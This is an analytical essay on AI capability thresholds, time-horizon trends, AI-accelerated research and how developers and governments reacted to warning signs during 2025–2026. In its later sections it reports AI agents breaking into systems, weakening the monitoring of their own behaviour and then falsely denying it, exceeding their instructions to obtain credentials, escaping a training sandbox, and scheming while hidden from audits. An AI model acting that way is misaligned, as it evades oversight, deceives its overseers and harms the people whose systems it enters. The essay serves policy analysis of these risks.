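Gains in dangerous abilities can be sudden in practice, although some readers took the 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" as proof that sudden gains were an illusion. A partly correct cyberattack may do no harm at all, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim, and that score does rise sharply. The paper suggests a way to anticipate the rise, which is to score the separate steps of a task. Those scores rise early and fairly steadily, but testers need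 to know what the steps are and allow for models that can retry a failed step.

### What task lengths show

Time horizons are the main evidence on how steadily capability has grown since. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential, which has a constant doubling time, fit much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger training runs might produce a leap in 2025, but they did not. The evidence up to then fit Christiano's view well.

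The four-month doubling in the worked example is therefore only slightly faster than the pace of 2025. Early 2026 looked faster still. In January, when the best model on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Anthropic released its next model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about twelve hours. Taken at face value, that is one doubling every two months.

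Cotra did not take the estimate at face value. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it has only a guess at how long a person would need. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, which is wider than the three-doubling buffer in the example. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A three-doubling buffer below 160 hours would put the trigger at 20 hours, already beyond what METR can reliably measure with those tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

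The estimated growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than the estimated horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, roughly the half-doubling of underestimation assumed above. A larger systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, e would be 1.2 doublings and the ten months of warning would fall to about seven. The error would cancel out only if people had also defined the feared level on METR's scale, with the same error.

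Some doublings are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A buffer covering that range spans almost four doublings but gives very little warning, because a model that can do the shorter tasks can almost do the longer ones.

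Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI agents can do in real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the research tasks their staff give to AI agents. At 80 per cent reliability, he calculates, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR accepts part of this criticism, describing its tasks as cleaner than real work because a program can mark them and their instructions are complete.

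A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If Naam is right and the danger depends on messy real work, then tests overestimate what models can do, e is about −5, and the three-doubling buffer gives 32 months of warning instead of ten. The extra time would improve safety but make it harder to keep sceptics in the agreement. The gap may be much smaller for some dangerous abilities, though. An agent trying to break into a computer usually gets clear feedback on whether it has succeeded, which makes hacking more like METR's tasks than like a research project.

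### Smooth averages and single skills

A smooth trend can still be fast. Going from tasks that take one hour to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires eleven doublings. If task length doubles every two months, that takes 22 months.

A steadily rising average can also hide sudden jumps in individual skills. If a different one of 50 skills went from 0 to 100 overnight each month, the average would rise by two points a month, even though no skill's earlier scores predicted its jump. Real skills don't behave quite like this, but the example shows why a general index can't replace a test of the particular ability people fear.

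Two results from 2026 illustrate the difference. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Over much the same months, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply. This test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar environments similar to simple video games and leaves it to work out the rules. When the test came out in March, people could solve all of the environments, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

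Even that rise could have been gradual. Suppose the score started at 1 per cent and the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose by the same amount every month. Quarterly tests would have shown about 7 per cent in June and 38 per cent in September. A trigger at 10 per cent would have given testers four and a half months before the score reached 70 per cent, or less if they had to wait for the next quarterly test. This rise may have been unusually quick because developers work especially hard on famous benchmarks, but someone who wanted a model to be good at hacking could work hard on that too.

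Success rates differ even among closely related tasks. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third of them and always failed at another third. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rates varied by type of work, from 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A buffer measured on software tasks could therefore be far too wide for one dangerous skill and already used up for another.

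### When AI speeds up its own improvement

The worked example treats g as a fixed number, but AI may be raising it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't mean proportionally better models, since researchers still have to wait for experiments and choose among ideas. METR's investigation inside Anthropic tried to measure the overall effect.

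Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared the pace of Anthropic's model improvement in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's best estimate was that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

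If task lengths were doubling every four months and that growth sped up by the same factors, a 15-month response would need a buffer of 5.4 doublings at the low end of METR's range and 11.75 at the high end. The trigger would then belong somewhere between 1/40 and 1/3,000 of the feared level, which is too wide a range for anyone to design a sensible threshold around.

The evidence for the acceleration has weaknesses. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could conclude that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The steeper line appears only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. So a rival or government that relies on public models may be estimating its warning time from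 an outdated growth rate.

Google's evidence is mixed. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help has so far only kept research at its old pace.

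Acceleration does the most damage when it compounds. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, so that the following three take 3.2, 2.6 and 2 months. The buffer of 4.25 doublings, which was just wide enough at a steady pace, now gives about 11 months instead of 15. All future doublings, however many there are, would fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. A response that takes two years would then be too late, however far off the feared level seemed. Shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas would break the pattern at some point, but not necessarily before capability reached that level.

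Yudkowsky has long compared this kind of feedback with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and the reaction died out each time until each neutron gave rise on average to slightly more than one other. Gradual increases in the inputs thus led to an abrupt change in the output. Such feedback could therefore produce something close to the sudden gains he expects without any single brilliant discovery.

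AI could also shorten the response. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That would speed up only the technical part of the response. If six of the twelve months are technical and six are negotiation, and AI doubles the speed of technical safety work and capability growth, the response shrinks to nine months. The parties then need twelve months in all, but the three-doubling buffer lasts only five.

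One remedy is to make the growth rate a trigger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model meets it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Such a trigger is useful because every other threshold depends on the growth rate. But once progress has doubled in speed, buffers designed for the old pace give only half as much warning, so the trigger would have to activate well before then.

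Christiano became alarmed without giving up his belief in continuous progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In September, Amodei gave the same range for when a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Anyone who accepts either estimate, and still needs 15 months between a missed test and working safeguards, would have to set the trigger at a level that models have already passed.

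## The assumption that warning signs will appear and persuade

Even a wide buffer achieves nothing if nobody notices that a model has entered it, or if people notice and carry on as before. Anyone who relies on a capability threshold to start shared restraint assumes that tests will reveal the danger before a catastrophe, that the results will be clear, and that clear results will persuade people who doubted the danger. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these assumptions more strongly than others.

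A warning reduces the risk only if the danger shows in time, the evidence is clear, and clear evidence persuades people, so the chances of these three conditions multiply. If each is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, and people who are persuaded then remove the risk completely, the warning works about 73 per cent of the time, leaving about 27 per cent of the risk. To cut the risk tenfold, each condition would have to be about 96.5 per cent likely. If the danger shows in time in 95 per cent of cases, but the evidence is clear only half the time and clear evidence persuades only half the time, the warning removes less than a quarter of the risk.

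### Whether the danger will show in time

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano gave a "well over 90%" chance that Anthropic's original ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. His tenfold estimate for very good policies rested on similar confidence. It also assumed very good implementation, and so took most of the persuading for granted. Christiano knew this, and wrote that almost all of the risk came from people failing to manage dangers that had already appeared.

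The reader who had called the tenfold figure wild also doubted that anyone could reliably classify a system as safe once it approached or passed human ability. Christiano answered that a standard only has to identify more than 90 per cent of the cases that really are unsafe. The reader thought 90 per cent was too low, and pointed out that a stricter standard means a longer pause. After another commenter mentioned how much regulation had probably reduced the harm from nuclear power and medicines, the reader raised their estimate of the reduction in risk from 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold. That would still remove only a fifth of the risk, compared with nine tenths under Christiano's estimate.

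Others in the thread worried about dangers nobody had thought to test for. Christiano agreed this was a valid concern. He thought there was a small but real risk even below Anthropic's threshold, and he would have voted for a lower one. But he didn't think pointing to unknown dangers would convince governments or developers to do much.

Yudkowsky had taken a much darker view in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. People look at one another to judge whether something is an emergency, and if everybody is trying to look calm, nobody moves. Yudkowsky argued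 that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows they can now leave without looking foolish, even though it isn't especially good evidence of a fire.

He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, and that even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

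The first scaling policies look like an attempt to supply the missing alarm. A published threshold would mark the point at which it became respectable to act, much as Critch had hoped demonstrations would persuade outsiders. Anthropic later said it had seen its thresholds in roughly this way. When it reached one, it would adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act too.

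The students in Yudkowsky's example could see the smoke, but a scheming model, which behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims, might give no visible warning. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and that they never flag a model that isn't. If their audit catches four in five scheming models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the model hides so well that the audit would catch it only one time in twenty, a clean result leaves the chance at 9.5 per cent. Testers who still trust the four-in-five figure will greatly underestimate the risk.

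The usual reply is that weak models will scheme badly before strong ones scheme well, so testers will catch some early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, makes a similar argument. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low, partly because it had found no dangerous lasting goals in Claude Opus 4.6, judged the model not deceptive enough to invalidate that finding, and considered it similar to earlier models. This is reasonable, but it stops working once a model becomes good enough at deception, and it depends on the gradual progress that Christiano expects and Yudkowsky doubts. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

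So far Christiano's prediction about timing has held up fairly well. AI agents misbehaved in plain view in 2026, before any of them caused a catastrophe. But people know about those agents only because they did not hide their behavior well, so they are weak evidence about models that can.

### What happened when Anthropic reached its biological threshold

Under Anthropic's policy by 2025, a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards if it had passed a capability threshold, or if the company could not yet show that it was far enough below one. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with only basic technical training with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the safeguards, but warned that another model might soon. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model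 needed them and might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

The safeguards were substantial. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of material about weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that repeatedly get past these defences. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For instance, two people had to authorise access to the weights. Because the weights are a large file, limits on the flow of data out of Anthropic's systems also made them harder to steal unnoticed.

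The evidence behind the decision was less definite. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others using a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The table lists this trial alongside the question sets and computer tasks that Anthropic reported the following February.

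| Test | Best result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| People planning to acquire a weapon | 2.53 times the score without AI (Claude Opus 4) | Threshold of 2.8 times |
| First long virology task | 0.89 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Human experts' 22% |

The models passed the tests they took alone. Opus 4 fell just short of the threshold in the trial with people, but the result was too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the model was on. The group with Claude scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, and the other group scored 25 per cent. If 25 per cent is exactly right, the threshold of 2.8 times that score is 70 per cent, well inside the Claude group's range of 50 to 76. Every participant made critical mistakes. Biosecurity specialists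 from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially raised the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would stop many attackers.

Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It didn't know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagreed about how much depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down. And its tests used safe substitutes for the real tasks, so a good score might not predict how well a model would perform over months of work on a weapon.

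### The trial that was meant to settle it

Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, and called the results ambiguous. It did not name the trial. The closest published match is the novice trial by Hong and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund it. But that paper appeared on 18 February 2026, and six days later Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's controlled trial as forthcoming, so he may have meant a different trial.

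Hong and colleagues' study shows why such trials have trouble settling an argument. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were 6.6 per cent without AI and 5.2 per cent with it, and with so few successes the trial had little power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them.

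Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The novices had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more confident it would have helped.

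Tests at a computer didn't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. Their accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 per cent, a large gain that still left most answers wrong. On one set of long virology problems, novices with AI did no better than those without it, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, later raised the scores of biologists with doctorates from 0.37 to 0.64 on plans for a biological catastrophe, but none of the plans was fully workable.

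### The grey zone

Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but it could not make a compelling case that it was high either. Karnofsky calls this situation the grey zone. In February 2026 he concluded that imagining a single "risk line" had been a mistake. The line would have had to come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risk, but late enough for intensive campaigning to have a realistic chance of producing global action.

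The zone is wide because the two cases need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a company can call the risk low while the chance of a dangerous ability is below 5 per cent, and a doubtful government will act only when it is above 80. A government that starts at 20 per cent therefore needs evidence that is 16 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. In the earlier example of a saturated question set, dangerous models passed 98 per cent of the time and harmless ones 90 per cent, so a pass is only about 1.09 times as likely from a dangerous model. Even thirty independent passes would not be enough, and thirty similar question sets would mostly repeat the same evidence.

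Better tests would leave less room for disagreement, but they take so long that sceptics and worried people can both say the results apply to an outdated model.

A company that acts early also has little reason of its own to find out whether its strongest model is dangerous, which is what others need to know before they act. Once Anthropic had put the safeguards on Opus 4, it required them for every later model that automated tests judged at least as capable. It kept the expensive planning trials for weaker models, to decide whether those could do without the safeguards, which is a sensible way to spend a testing budget.

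A company has some reason not to find out whether its model has passed a higher threshold. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model past the next level could have been extremely damaging, because Anthropic's policy at the time implied a pause that rivals would not join. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but an outsider who reads that a model is "not yet past the threshold" has to allow for that pressure.

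In its 2023 escape clause, METR assumed a much more dramatic moment, when a company would alarm governments by announcing that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now expects that a company that stopped alone in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

Advocates of more caution can reply that the zone is partly a political choice. If developers had to prove that a model is safe, failing to show that the risk is low would be enough to justify caution, without anyone having to show that it is high. This is correct, and some of Christiano's readers asked for that burden of proof in 2023. Christiano answered that nobody can shift it "by fiat", because the people who would have to impose it must first be worried. Karnofsky later reached much the same view, saying that he and METR had probably overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous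 until proven safe.

### Who was persuaded in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the hope of using thresholds to build agreement about risk had mostly not worked out, and that its own uncertainty had weakened its case to others. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and their involvement was "not something that is happening organically" as AI crossed thresholds.

A different kind of evidence appeared over the following months. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

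The Medicare case persuaded at least one government after years of test scores had failed to. Nobody needed a threat model to understand it, and it happened to people who had no part in the test. But the agent broke in during June, and the government learned of it only in September. If task lengths double every four months, a three-month delay uses up three quarters of a doubling, or a quarter of the three-doubling buffer in the earlier example, before anyone outside the company can begin to respond. The incident may also persuade people of the wrong thing, since a minister can conclude that AI companies need stricter data protection rules without changing their view of loss of control.

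Some incidents were harder to interpret. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A few years earlier this might have been a textbook example of a warning sign. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. This looks much like the biological grey zone, except that no laboratory trial, however large, would show what the agent was trying to do.

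On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their agreement carries more weight than another letter from campaigners would, because they are better placed than almost anyone to see unpublished evidence and many would lose money if development slowed. The letter is weaker evidence that warning signs persuade doubters, since many of the signatories may have been worried for years. They also asked for the means to slow down, which is much less than asking for a halt.

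A clearer example is OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53 but changed its mind because of an incident, the Hugging Face break-in, rather than a test score.

Real cases have begun to change the discussion of biological weapons too. In September, Anthropic published a 154-page document on misuse of its models, including attempts at research that could have led to such weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains that this danger had received less attention than cyberattacks or misaligned agents, partly because earlier examples came from research settings. It quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, calling them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. WDBO notes that the document came out two days after an Anthropic researcher announced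 his resignation over the industry's conduct.

These cases reduce one of Anthropic's uncertainties by suggesting that some capable people do want this kind of help, but they don't show how far those people would have got with the model's help. Newspapers described the same findings differently. The New York Times wrote of "possible efforts", while the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons.

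Outsiders don't always agree on which sign matters. Most coverage of Anthropic's August risk report led with the increase in its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web said the more serious disclosure was that the company had run contractors' chats for eleven months without its filters against biological weapons.

### Signs that people got used to

A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, uses this history to argue for a pause. It asks developers to behave as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago. It suggests that someone in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Because models have since done all of these things or come close, the post argues, companies should pause until safety researchers at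 least agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place. The post adds that it hardly matters whether a model has strictly met each condition, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is.

One weakness is that nobody made these promises. Conditions that have already been met are easy to choose in hindsight, and some of these are poor ones. "Some degree" of agency describes an ordinary coding assistant, so a commitment to halt at that point would have stopped much harmless software. An escape in a toy example shows that escape is possible, but not that it is likely or would do much damage. A sceptic who had signed in 2020 would now feel entitled to call the alarm false.

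The argument is stronger if it is about habituation. A good early warning comes well before the disaster, so for some time nothing terrible happens and the warning looks the same as a false alarm. If people relax a little after each sign, they will be calmest about the signs that came early enough to be useful. Written commitments should help because they record what people found alarming before they got used to it.

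A fairer test would use the commitments that companies wrote in advance. Anthropic's promise about biological weapons passes reasonably well, because the company adopted the safeguards as soon as it could no longer rule out the danger. But that promise required safeguards that Anthropic could build while continuing to develop AI. The company revised its policy in February 2026, before declaring that any model had passed the levels that would have required a pause.

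The other reply to the retroactive argument is that the response has been slow but is now building. The employees' letter, OpenAI's reversal and the Australian government's plans all came within a few months, after years of seemingly little progress. People who demanded an immediate pause didn't get one either, so the lack of a halt is not unique to conditional promises. But accepting this reply means giving up much of the original plan, which was for capability tests to persuade people before anything went wrong. Most of the movement in 2026 came after things had gone wrong. One of Christiano's readers had written in 2023 that humanity needed a "colossal but survivable AI scare". The incidents of 2026 were survivable, but nobody can control the size of the next one to ensure that it convinces the remaining doubters and still leaves them time to act.

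## What developers and governments did when thresholds were reached

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each announced that one of its models had reached a capability threshold, or had come close enough to need precautions. They nearly always added safeguards and carried on, and occasionally they limited who could use the model. No company had announced a pause in development solely because a model had reached a threshold, though OpenAI twice stopped training after its agents misbehaved.

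| When | Model and danger | Company's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattack | Past an early warning, below the threshold | Faster work on safeguards; release |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards; release |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule it out | Safeguards; release |
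| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons of mass destruction | Past an early warning | Extra safeguards; release |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattack | Could not rule it out | Safeguards; release |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, several dangers | Unsure about known biological weapons; below the threshold for automated research | Access for selected partners only |
| September 2026 | Astra, cyberattack | Reached the highest level | Stronger safeguards for release |

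### Safeguards that let the company carry on

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations.

OpenAI's models approached that level quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that their scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI judged the November model to be below High, but by December it was planning as though every new model might reach that level.

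OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three of the company's warning tests. The tests covered professional-level hacking puzzles, reliable exploitation of flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model must do well on all three to count as High, but that doing well doesn't prove it has reached that level, partly because the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that it was. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards included automated monitoring and restricting advanced functions to trusted users. In March, OpenAI applied safeguards for the same level to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

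As Anthropic had with Opus 4, OpenAI acted on a suspicion, and the required response still allowed it to sell the model.

### A model held back for another reason

Anthropic went further in April 2026 and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

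Anthropic limited the model's release more strictly than any earlier one because of its hacking ability. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's responsible scaling policy had not required this. The version in force had no threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February.

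The system card also shows how flexible a written threshold can be. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, because they make such people more productive in general. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, found that the model fell short of that, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic's reading is sensible, since a threshold that an ordinary research assistant could cross would be useless. But a rival would see that Anthropic had arguably crossed the threshold as written and then said it had meant a higher one.

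Anthropic also decided that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model had done so well on the most objective tests that Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on reports from its own staff.

Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. This arrangement limits misuse by the public, but it protects much less against a model misbehaving inside the company or someone stealing the model's weights.

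### The pauses followed incidents

Astra is the closest case to a slowdown caused by a threshold. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it would secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. If compute were the only constraint, the monitored work would take a fifth longer.

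Two weeks later OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI seems to have spent the weeks before the announcement working out those safeguards, which is roughly how an if-then commitment is meant to work. But it was also rewriting the policy at the time, so it was helping to decide which safeguards would count as adequate. By November a model of that name, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available.

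Incidents, rather than capability thresholds, prompted OpenAI's two actual halts. The company first stopped development in July, after the Hugging Face break-in became public. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it stopped again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education system, and in another they had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later linked the September pause to an agent that had escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

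These halts are evidence that a leading company can stop alone. OpenAI stopped at short notice while its competitors carried on, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI alone set the terms for restarting. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

Governments did less, and none had required a stop at any threshold in the table. In the week of OpenAI's second halt, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate on safety. Condon reports that Trump later told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

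### How escape clauses tie restraint to rivals

Each of these policies allowed exceptions. METR's 2023 escape clause depended on the risks from other developers' scaling, while Anthropic's first policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

Anthropic then widened its exception. Williams and Freund trace the change to the second version of the policy, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

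In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause, under which it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

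Outsiders can check OpenAI's condition more easily than they could check Anthropic's. OpenAI's depends on a rival's release, which is public, and people can test the released model. Anthropic's depended on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, probably based on private information. People could still disagree widely about which safeguards are "comparable" under OpenAI's condition.

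Such clauses exist because a careful company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a careless one. A company may also refuse to sign anything that could require it to fall behind for no benefit.

The drawback of conditional promises is that one failure can release everybody. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. If the promises are unconditional, an average of 4.5 developers keep them. If each promise lapses as soon as any other developer breaks its own, all five keep their promises 59 per cent of the time and otherwise none does, so the average falls to about three. The threat of collapse might make each developer more careful, as the threat of a price war does in a cartel. But this works only if developers can see one another's conduct, and they see little of it.

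### Anthropic's third version

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and dropped the commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Besides the grey zone and the political climate, Anthropic cited requirements at the higher levels that a single company might be unable to meet, giving security as an example. The research organisation RAND has described a level of protection meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says this level is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

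Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so leniently that it would always comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

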